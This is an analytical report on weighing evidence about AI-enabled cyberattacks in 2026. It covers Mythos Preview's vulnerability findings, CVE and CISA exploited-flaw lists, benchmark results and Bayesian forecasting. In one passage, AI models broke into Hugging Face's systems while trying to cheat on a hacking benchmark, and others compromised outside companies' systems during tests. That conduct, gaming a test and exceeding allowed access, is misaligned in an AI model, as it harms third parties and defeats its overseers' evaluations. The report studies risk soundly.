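Anthropic can also point out that the dashboard covers only its own work on open-source software. KIberblick notes that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic says those partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, though outsiders can't check that figure either. If the figure is right, most of Glasswing's results are missing from the numbers that VulnCheck criticised.

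That lack of detail is the critics' best argument. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the evidence. Anthropic had good reasons to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the hashes it published can't show whether a finding is real, and about 80% of the candidates have no hash. Anthropic also left the ledger unchanged for three months while its own deadlines passed.

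VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it gains attention from a harsh verdict. KIberblick found that its individual figures were correct, but VulnCheck made errors in interpreting them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027. The number of published findings could then jump simply because Anthropic is waiting less time to disclose them, so the series will become harder to compare over time.

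### What tests of the model show

Benchmarks test a model directly, without waiting for a maintainer to patch anything or an attacker to make a mistake. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

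Some people had concluded that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received in April. Several older benchmarks had also become too easy for both models to show a difference.

Epoch AI's answer was much less clear for finding flaws. Severe CVEs at major vendors rose steeply after the launch, but so did spending on finding them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a bigger budget. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of spending would require running Mythos and an older model on the same code with the same budget.

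In Anthropic's own tests, Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash each run produced. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many with the same number of attempts. The runs may have differed in cost, and a crash is not always a vulnerability. Still, this difference is much smaller than the more than tenfold difference at Mozilla, and more searching may explain part of that gap.

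Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main gains were probably fewer false findings and better judgement of which flaws matter. The ratings Garrity published in September cast some doubt on the gain in judgement, although a model can overrate severity and still judge it better than earlier models did.

The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control, and it estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

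The model got stuck on a second simulation, this one of an industrial site. Epoch AI reports that the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

These results are good evidence for Anthropic's claims about exploitation, but only against easy targets. The simulated networks had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

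### Outside sources with links to developers

Several sources that appear to confirm Anthropic's claims independently include Anthropic's own work, most clearly the CVE catalogue. Anthropic's Glasswing project exists to find flaws, many of which become CVEs. Epoch AI's severity chart is not independent of the project, because eight of the 21 organisations in the chart correspond to Glasswing launch partners, and Mozilla and Apache also took part.

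Anthropic also has financial and administrative links to the CVE record. In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity found that CVEs from Apache rose by 170% early in the year, and Anthropic had donated $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation to help its maintainers handle flaws found by AI. Forkast reports that Anthropic has become a CNA, which lets it assign CVE identifiers itself.

Security professionals often cite Verizon's yearly report on data breaches as an outside view of what attackers do, but Anthropic supplied some of the results in the 2026 edition, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). Those results come from an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second.

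Anthropic selected these accounts and designed the risk score, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. A forecaster who uses both Anthropic's analysis and the matching part of Verizon's report is counting the same evidence twice. The data end in March 2026, so they can't show any effect of the Mythos launch.

Google has the most roles. It develops the Gemini models, takes part in Glasswing, publishes CVEs for Chrome and tracks exploitation through its Threat Intelligence Group. It benefits if people believe that AI-assisted attacks are a serious problem that AI-assisted defence can solve. This doesn't make its exploitation data wrong, and its analysts see attacks that few others can.

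Even the tests are not fully independent of Anthropic. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's jump to four benchmarks. Anthropic built one and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The fourth is a set of simulated networks that the British institute designed and tested the model on itself. Those results are the most independent evidence about the model's abilities, although the institute presumably needed Anthropic's permission to use a restricted model.

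VulnCheck's critique also depends on Anthropic, since most of its figures come from Anthropic's ledger and dashboard. The lists of exploited flaws kept by VulnCheck and CISA do not depend on Anthropic.

### Which claims held up

| Claim or forecast from April | Result by early December | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model had found thousands of serious flaws | Partly supported | Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 as high or critical by May, and the rest is extrapolation or partners' own counts |
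| Some were in every major operating system and browser | Could not test | The public list covers only open-source software, such as Linux and FreeBSD |
| It found nearly all of them without human steering | Could not test | CVE credits don't record how much people helped |
| Its severity ratings would hold up in a larger sample | Contradicted | Reviewers and maintainers often gave lower ratings |
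| It was a leap in writing exploits | Supported | Benchmarks and the British institute's tests |
| It was a leap in finding flaws | Unclear | Spending rose at the same time |
| Similar abilities would soon spread | Partly supported | By June GPT-5.5 was close to the early version of Mythos Preview |
| Attacks could become much more frequent and destructive | Could not test | No record identifies the model behind most attacks |

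The public records were most useful for checking the claims about finding flaws. CVEs, patches and maintainers' ratings confirmed that many findings were real but showed that the model's severity ratings were too high. They provided almost no evidence about exploit writing, because a CVE record doesn't show whether the finder could build a working attack. VulnCheck's charge of hype is fair for the severity ratings and for how little Anthropic let others verify, but the tests contradict it on exploit writing.

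The forecast of harm is the claim that matters most for policy, but it was too vague to test. CISA's list of exploited flaws grew faster from August, but it doesn't show whether attackers had models like Mythos Preview. The forecast was also conditional on a lack of safeguards, so Anthropic could have credited the safeguards and Glasswing if attacks had stayed flat, or said it had warned everyone if they had risen sharply. To be testable against the public record, the forecast needed a date, a named list and a minimum number of additions.

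## How much weight forecasters should give each signal

In 2026 severe CVEs rose several times over, CISA's list of exploited flaws grew faster from August, and AI developers warned that their models were dangerous. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI is helping attackers a great deal should take account of all this, but some of it deserves far more weight than the rest. Bayes' rule gives the size of each adjustment:

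Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% belief has odds of 1 and a 75% belief has odds of 3. Prior odds are the forecaster's odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so a ratio of 3 raises a 50% belief to 75%. If the ratio is 1, the belief should not change, even if the evidence looks alarming.

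### Three explanations and what they predict

Asking only whether AI gives attackers large uplift is too crude, because a model can be very capable while few attackers use it. Three explanations cover most of the disagreement:

- *Heavy use.* Attackers use AI and carry out many more successful attacks than they would without it, say at least 25% more a year.
- *Unused ability.* AI could help attackers this much, but most of them can't get good enough models or don't need them.
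- *Small uplift.* AI would add little even for attackers who had the best models and tried to use them.

| Signal | Heavy use | Unused ability | Small uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe CVEs | Sharp rise, if defenders have similar models | Sharp rise, if defenders have the models | Little change, unless vendors search harder |
| Advisories | Alerts that describe AI-assisted break-ins | Many patches and general warnings, few break-ins | General warnings at most |
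| Exploited lists | Rise after a delay, unless attackers keep using the same flaws | Little change | Little change |
| Developer claims | Strong claims, plus reports of successful misuse | Strong claims, few reports of successful misuse | Strong claims are still possible, since developers gain from them |
| Independent tests | Strong results | Strong results | Weak results |

Severe CVEs and independent tests can be evidence that AI's cyber uplift is not small, but they hardly help forecasters tell whether attackers use that ability heavily or not at all. Forecasters can learn that only from evidence about attacks.

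For illustration, a forecaster might start with 30% on heavy use, 40% on unused ability and 30% on small uplift. Severe CVEs at major vendors then surge. The forecaster thinks this had an 80% chance of happening under either heavy use or unused ability, and a 30% chance under small uplift. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance and rescaling to total 100% gives 37%, 49% and 14%. Heavy use has become more likely only because small uplift has become less likely, and the odds of heavy use relative to unused ability are still 3 to 4.

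A quiet year then follows on the exploited-vulnerability lists, which had a 30% chance under heavy use and 90% under each of the other explanations. The probabilities become 16% for heavy use, 65% for unused ability and 18% for hype. In this example, the quiet year mostly raises the probability of unused ability, which could turn into heavy use as soon as attackers get better access. Someone who compared only "large uplift" with "hype" might take the same year as a sign of hype.

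In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Garrity argues from VulnCheck's data that frontier models are so far "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage". The data do show that defenders benefit, but they would look much the same if attackers were also using AI heavily to exploit other flaws or break in with stolen passwords.

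Forecasters can account for how widely a model is released. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply a model's expected harm by a number that depends on access. The number is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface and less than 1 for a restricted one. It can exceed 1 for a model that people can download, because attackers can copy it, modify it and remove its safeguards. The researchers chose these values as illustrative guesses and acknowledge that evidence is weakest on this point. Still, the multiplier shows why forecasters should expect little change in exploited-vulnerability lists after a restricted release, even if the model is extremely capable.

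### What a quiet record is worth

Suppose that if attackers were using AI heavily, a surge in exploitation would have a 20% chance of being visible after three months and a 70% chance after twelve, and that the chance of a false alarm, where the lists show a surge for other reasons, is 5% after three months and 10% after twelve. These numbers are illustrative too, though the low chance of seeing a surge at three months reflects the reporting delays described earlier.

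| | After three months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visible surge under heavy use | 20% | 70% |
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a quiet record | 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84 | 0.30 ÷ 0.90 = 0.33 |
| A 50% belief falls to | 46% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio of a surge | 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 | 0.70 ÷ 0.10 = 7 |
| A 50% belief rises to | 80% | 88% |

Three quiet months are almost no evidence against AI cyber uplift, because the lists would probably have been quiet even if the uplift were real. Twelve quiet months halve the forecaster's belief in uplift. The forecaster shouldn't apply both ratios, since the twelve-month record already includes the first three months.

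Forecasters should count time from when attackers get access to the model. If a developer restricts a model for nine months after announcing it and a rival then releases an equally good one to everybody, a list that shows no increase a year after the announcement belongs in the three-month column, because attackers have had access for only three months.

### When reporting changes cause false alarms

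The weight a surge deserves as evidence depends heavily on how often the lists would rise for some other reason. If an agency starts accepting evidence from more companies, for example, the chance of a false alarm over twelve months might go up from 10% to 40%. The likelihood ratio of a surge would then drop from 7 to 0.70 ÷ 0.40 = 1.75, and a surge would raise a 50% belief to only 64%.

A quiet record also becomes weaker evidence against heavy use, because false alarms make a quiet record less likely when there is no heavy use. Its ratio moves from 0.33 to 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, so the belief falls to 33% instead of 25%.

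The rise in CISA's additions since August is closer to the weaker case, given the new directive and the larger number of newly published flaws. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable. Exploitation of high-risk flaws also increased in Google's data, which might justify a slightly higher ratio.

Forecasters can lower the false-alarm rate for CVE counts by following a fixed panel of vendors. For exploited flaws, they could similarly count only reports from organisations that were already reporting two years ago.

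### Sources that share an origin

Forecasters can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Otherwise, they need to calculate the second ratio given the first piece of evidence. If a news site copies a government alert, the copy would exist whether or not the alert is right, so its ratio given the alert is 1.

Forecasters who treat documents with a shared origin as independent evidence will be far too confident. The cryptography warnings of December 2026 produced six documents that all go back to two companies' disclosures. If a forecaster gave each document a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplied them, the combined ratio would be 729, and a 50% belief would rise to 99.9%. Counting the shared origin once, with a ratio of 3, would raise it to 75%.

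Many sources overlap only in part. Suppose one agency would issue a warning with a probability of 60% if a threat is serious and 20% if it isn't, so its warning triples the odds that the threat is serious. A second agency repeats the first agency's conclusion 80% of the time and makes its own equally good assessment the other 20%. Once the first agency has issued a warning, the second has a 92% chance of issuing one if the threat is serious (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) and an 84% chance if it isn't (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The second warning therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Together, the two warnings multiply the odds by about 3.3, compared with 9 if the agencies were independent.

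Exploitation data overlap in the same way. The *July 2026 CVE Landscape* from Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, identifies 85 high-impact flaws for the month, 44% more than in June. Of these, 26 came from CISA's list, so a forecaster who uses both sources counts those flaws twice. The 85 flaws are also not independent of each other. Recorded Future links 12 of them to a single botnet, Dysphoria, which takes over routers, cameras and similar devices, so one investigation of one criminal operation can noticeably change the monthly total.

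A forecaster with many overlapping sources may find it easier to draw them as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and the probabilities for each item depend on the items with arrows leading to it. One arrow would run from an attack to the victim's report, and two more from that report to CISA's list and Recorded Future's. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend such networks for combining different kinds of evidence about AI and cyberattacks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. The diagram prevents double counting only if the forecaster knows where each source got its information, which CISA's public file doesn't include.

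### Developer claims

The same rule applies to AI companies' statements about their own models. Forecasters should ask how likely a company would have been to make the statement if it were false.

A company that sells AI has an incentive to describe its model as a major advance. Suppose the probability that it does so is 90% if the model is a major advance and 60% if the model is only somewhat better. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 50% belief that the model is a major advance to 60%. This is some evidence, but much weaker than news coverage of a launch might suggest.

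Checkable detail raises the ratio because it makes a false statement riskier. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions that the lack of detail in Anthropic's announcement angered many observers. Statements from Anthropic's partners often had the same problem. For example, Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks said publicly that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Outsiders can learn little from that comparison without knowing what the testers usually find in a year.

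Developers' formal definitions of dangerous ability also differ in how easy they are to check. In the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected, Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift", while the start-up Magic specifies at least a tenfold cut in an expert's cost of finding new zero-days. Magic's threshold would be difficult to test, but two people who ran the test could agree on the result.

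A true result can still mislead if the company chose it from many. According to Epoch AI's notes on its benchmarks, OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, while the British institute reports averages over single attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at each network would solve about 81% of the networks under OpenAI's rule. That rule may be fair if attackers can retry without getting caught, but the resulting score isn't comparable with a single-attempt score.

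Companies may also want to understate dangerous abilities, since a high hacking score may bring unwelcome scrutiny. Forecasters seem to have overestimated this effect. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress for 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. Many of those who explained their forecasts expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores. Only a few dozen people gave reasons, so this is weak evidence about why the forecasts were too low, but it counts against assuming that companies hide such results.

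Forecasters should consider a company's record on a subject when deciding how much weight to give its next claim about that subject. Outside tests supported Anthropic's claims about exploit writing, but reviewers and maintainers often disagreed with its model's severity ratings. Forecasters should therefore discount Anthropic's next severity estimate more than its next claim about exploits.

Statements that hurt the company making them deserve more weight. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported in late July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. The models had chained together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had compromised outside companies' systems during tests, without finding or exploiting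 any complex flaws.

OpenAI would have had little reason to invent an incident that exposed it to lawsuits and regulation, and Hugging Face could have contradicted a false account. Forecasters should still discount OpenAI's account a little, because a story about an AI that breaks into real companies also advertises the AI's power. The incident is evidence of the model's ability, but not of whether criminals have a similar model.

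Developers' reports of misuse bear more directly on that question. Jackson and colleagues describe two from Anthropic in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. Publishing such reports is partly against the company's interest, because they show that its safeguards failed. But the company decides which cases to publish, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

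### Independent tests

A good result on an outside body's tests is stronger evidence of ability than a developer's announcement, because the developer doesn't choose the tasks or the scoring. If a model with a real leap in ability has a 90% chance of doing well and a model without one has a 10% chance, the likelihood ratio for a good result is 9.

A test can understate or overstate what a model could do in a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens (units of text) per attempt on its simulated networks. The model was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker with more money might get further. However, the simulations had no defenders, which made them easier to attack than a defended network.

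Tests can also become too easy. The institute estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured in the time a human expert would need. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 this length seemed to be doubling about every eight months. A later estimate, made before Mythos Preview, was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose above both trends and scored too high for the tests to measure precisely. A later version of Mythos completed all of the institute's attack simulations. Forecasters can conclude that ability is growing fast, but they shouldn't trust any particular doubling time much.

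Strong test results are much weaker evidence of heavy use. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a forecaster assigns 30% to small uplift, 40% to unused ability and 30% to heavy use. Suppose also that the probability of strong results is 20% under small uplift and 90% under each of the other two. The average probability of strong results without heavy use is then 60%, so the likelihood ratio for heavy use is only 1.5 (90% / 60%).

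### Are attackers short of exploits?

How much an exploited-vulnerability list should change if attackers use AI heavily depends on whether they need new exploits. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, the security writer Joshua Saxe argues that most don't, because they pick the easiest way to get money or secrets or cause disruption, and phishing, stolen passwords and well-known flaws usually work.

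Saxe supports this by looking back at earlier predictions. Deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbots that write convincing messages are now nearly free and easy to use, but Saxe argues that they haven't caused the flood of scams and misinformation we would expect if better tools led directly to more attacks. In Saxe's view, attackers sometimes choose the new tool but often don't. Using a new exploit against a real target takes more skill and infrastructure than sending better phishing emails, so Saxe expects attackers to adopt AI vulnerability research slowly as well.

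Incident data partly support Saxe. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites figures showing that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that identity weaknesses, such as stolen logins, played a material role in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. It also cites an 89% increase from 2024 to 2025 in attacks by adversaries using AI, and most of those attacks relied on existing methods.

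The comparison with scams is more doubtful. A reader of Saxe's essay replied that losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre had risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, which looks like a flood, but much of that growth came before AI tools were good or widely available. Anterola and colleagues cite losses of $16.6 billion for 2024, which implies average growth of 41% a year from 2020 to 2024 and 26% in 2025. These figures don't show an acceleration as AI improved, although losses might have levelled off without it.

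Saxe's argument also covers only AI help with new exploits. AI agents can try stolen passwords, search a network and sort stolen files without one. CISA describes attackers who hit more organisations through the same vulnerabilities, which fits Saxe's view of exploits but is still a case of uplift. Saxe's argument therefore gives forecasters good reason to expect little change in exploited-vulnerability lists, but much weaker reason to expect little harm.

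Some attackers do lack exploits. CSIS expects mid-tier groups to gain the most from AI because they are skilled enough to check a model's output but can't match the speed and scale of elite groups. Computer worms, programs that spread between machines by themselves, are a more extreme case. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies a shortage of elite exploits as a possible bottleneck. GovAI surveyed security experts and forecasters in 2025, before Mythos Preview. When respondents assumed that AI had made the ability to write such exploits widely available, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the evidence patchy. But a single worm could matter more than thousands of ordinary break-ins while adding perhaps only a few entries to CISA's list.

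IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* disagrees with Saxe about speed. The think tank expects attackers to automate faster than defenders because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers. This is plausible for criminals who don't need anyone's approval to try a new tool. Saxe would presumably reply that attackers can have an incentive to automate without needing new exploits.

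Saxe suggests asking which groups of attackers a better model would "unblock" and how much more they would then achieve. A forecaster who answered this for each group before looking at the lists could replace the 70% assumed above with a much better estimate of how likely a surge is under heavy use.

### Threat data as a baseline

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to do this with numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

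Annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting in and moving through the network. The researchers first estimate each quantity for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. Then they ask experts how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.

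The researchers use public threat data to set the baseline. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they start with about 700 affiliates, which are groups that rent ransomware from its developers. They assume that roughly 200 of these are syndicates of about ten people, that 40% of the syndicates target companies of that size, and that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data. They then apply survey data from the security firm Sophos, in which about 29% of attacks began with an exploited vulnerability. That leaves about ten groups, each making around 200 attempts a year.

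The estimate depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. Other sources the researchers list put the share of ransomware cases with data theft as high as 96%, and using that figure instead of 40% would give about 22 groups. The researchers' own range is 1 to 40 groups making 75 to 500 attempts each, which gives a total of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts, the new total would still be well inside that range.

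Murray and colleagues explain that better data are hard to find because attackers rarely publish their failures, victims conceal attacks to protect their reputations, and almost nobody reports how often each step of an attack succeeds. Loss figures are also incomplete. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI for 2024 as a lower bound and use an estimate of $500 billion for the world's annual cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

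In seven of the nine models, AI as good as the best available in late 2025 increased expected harm. It slightly reduced expected harm in the models for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the estimators expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. Most of these estimates came from a language model simulating various experts. Nine human experts assessed only the model for ransomware against smaller companies, and they predicted much more uplift than the language model did. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

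The results are also out of date. The researchers calculated a separate, higher set of estimates for AI that can solve every task in their two benchmarks. Those estimates are now more relevant, because Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview can solve almost every task in one of the benchmarks, Cybench.

The models leave out safeguards and assume that attackers have full access to the AI, so they estimate how bad heavy use would be, not how likely it is. A forecaster can add a probability that attackers get access, which would account for AI ability that goes unused.

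The structure still helps show what the lists miss. If AI raised each of the four quantities by 20%, annual harm would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. CISA's list could stay the same, because none of these changes requires attackers to exploit a new flaw.

Older records are better than new ones for the baseline, which estimates what would happen without AI. Murray and colleagues mostly used data from before attackers widely adopted AI. A forecaster who added attacks from 2026 would include some of AI's effect in the baseline and so underestimate uplift.

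### Scoring a forecast about CISA's list

Forecasting sites now ask about these records directly. On one of them, Metaculus, 131 people forecast how many flaws CISA would add to its list in July 2026. The table shows their probabilities and how far each was from the outcome:

| Additions in July 2026 | Probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or fewer | 20.4% | 0.04 |
| 18–22 | 30.7% | 0.09 |
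| 23–27 (correct) | 27.1% | 0.53 |
| 28–32 | 14.0% | 0.02 |
| 33 or more | 7.8% | 0.01 |

CISA added 26, according to both 0dayNews and Recorded Future. The forecasters had given the range containing 26 a 27.1% probability. Their Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across the five ranges, is 0.69, and a perfect forecast would score 0. They did slightly better than if they had given every range 20%, which would score 0.80.

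A simple calculation would have done about as well as the forecasters. CISA had added an average of 24.3 flaws a month in the first half of the year, which implies a probability of about 28% for the correct range, after adjusting for flaws being added in batches. The forecasters put 51% on 22 or fewer additions, compared with about 40% from the calculation, but one question is far too little evidence to judge their skill.

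The result is also very weak evidence about AI. Suppose CISA would add 24 flaws in an average month without heavy AI use and 30 with it. A total between 23 and 27 has a probability of about 28% in the first case and 21% in the second, so it would lower a 50% belief in heavy use to about 43%. Questions about six months are much more informative, because the expected totals would be 144 and 180, which are about two standard deviations apart, compared with less than one for a single month.

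### Writing a good resolution rule

A forecasting question about security data needs a rule that lets two people reach the same answer later. For CISA's list, the rule should specify the file, assign entries to months by the "date added" column, and set a day for saving a copy. The day matters because the data can change. Epoch AI revised its figures for severe CVEs, so a question about whether June would reach 3.5 times the previous record could have resolved either way, depending on when someone checked.

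The rule should also cover old flaws. On 15 July, CISA (2026) announced two additions, one with a 2023 identifier and one with a 2026 identifier. Both count as additions, but only the newer one could count as an exploited flaw published in 2026.

Policy changes are harder to handle. CISA (2026) already cited its new directive in a notice on 18 June, so anyone forecasting July's total had to guess how the directive would affect listing. Question writers can't prevent such changes, but they can state in advance whether one voids the question and ask a parallel question about VulnCheck's list.

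Questions that depend on a developer's own risk categories are the most likely to become unanswerable, because the developer can drop a category. The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category, so the question had no answer. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic had put off setting a formal threshold for cyberattacks and then dropped the category in February 2026. A question about when one of Anthropic's models would cross that threshold could never have been answered.

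A usable question might read: "Will CISA's exploited-vulnerability file, as downloaded at noon UTC on 15 July 2027, contain at least 230 entries with a date added from 1 January to 30 June 2027?" That threshold matches the pace since August 2026. To connect the answer to AI, the question writer could ask for two forecasts, one assuming that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview exists by the end of 2026 and one assuming that none does. GovAI's survey used a similar condition. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much the forecasters expect access to matter, although attacks might rise for other reasons in the same years that models spread.

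### Recommended uses

In a rough calculation using the evidence from 2026, a forecaster might start at 30% for heavy use. Strong independent tests, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raise this to 39%. The faster growth of CISA's list, with a ratio of 2, raises it to 56%, and CISA's alert about AI-assisted break-ins at government bodies, with a ratio of 3, raises it to 79%. The alert overlaps little with the list because it describes attackers who mostly used the same vulnerabilities as before. But CISA gave no figures for how much more the attackers achieved, and a forecaster who lowered the alert's ratio to 1.5 for that reason would end at 66%.

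The ratios below are judgements of the same kind. They compare heavy use with the other two explanations combined, and they apply to strong signals, such as a sustained rise or a detailed alert.

| Signal | Best use | Ratio for heavy use | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVEs | Forecasting the workload of people who process records | About 1 | Use one counter throughout |
| Severe CVEs at a fixed panel of vendors | Detecting faster discovery of flaws | 1 to 1.5 | Allow for more spending on searches |
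| Patch bulletins | Checking how many flaws attackers used before the fix | About 1 for the total | Ignore the timing of large batches |
| General government warnings | Tracking official concern | 1 to 1.5 | Count a shared origin once |
| Alerts based on an agency's own incident work | Establishing that attackers use AI successfully | 1.5 to 5 | Look for numbers and a comparison with other attacks |
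| CISA KEV | Deciding what to patch, and half-yearly forecast questions | About 2 | Check for changes in listing practice |
| VulnCheck KEV | Measuring how many new flaws attackers exploit within a month | 2 to 3 | Wait for late reports, and keep the set of reporters fixed |
| Developers' claims about ability | Early warning of what models may soon do | 1 to 1.5 | Discount claims that nobody can check |
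| Developers' reports of misuse | Learning how attackers use AI | 1.5 to 3 | Don't treat the number of cases as a rate |
| Independent tests | Estimating ability | About 1.5 | Ask whether the targets had defenders |
| Threat data from before AI adoption | Setting the baseline for a risk model | None, since it predates the question | Keep the full range of uncertainty |
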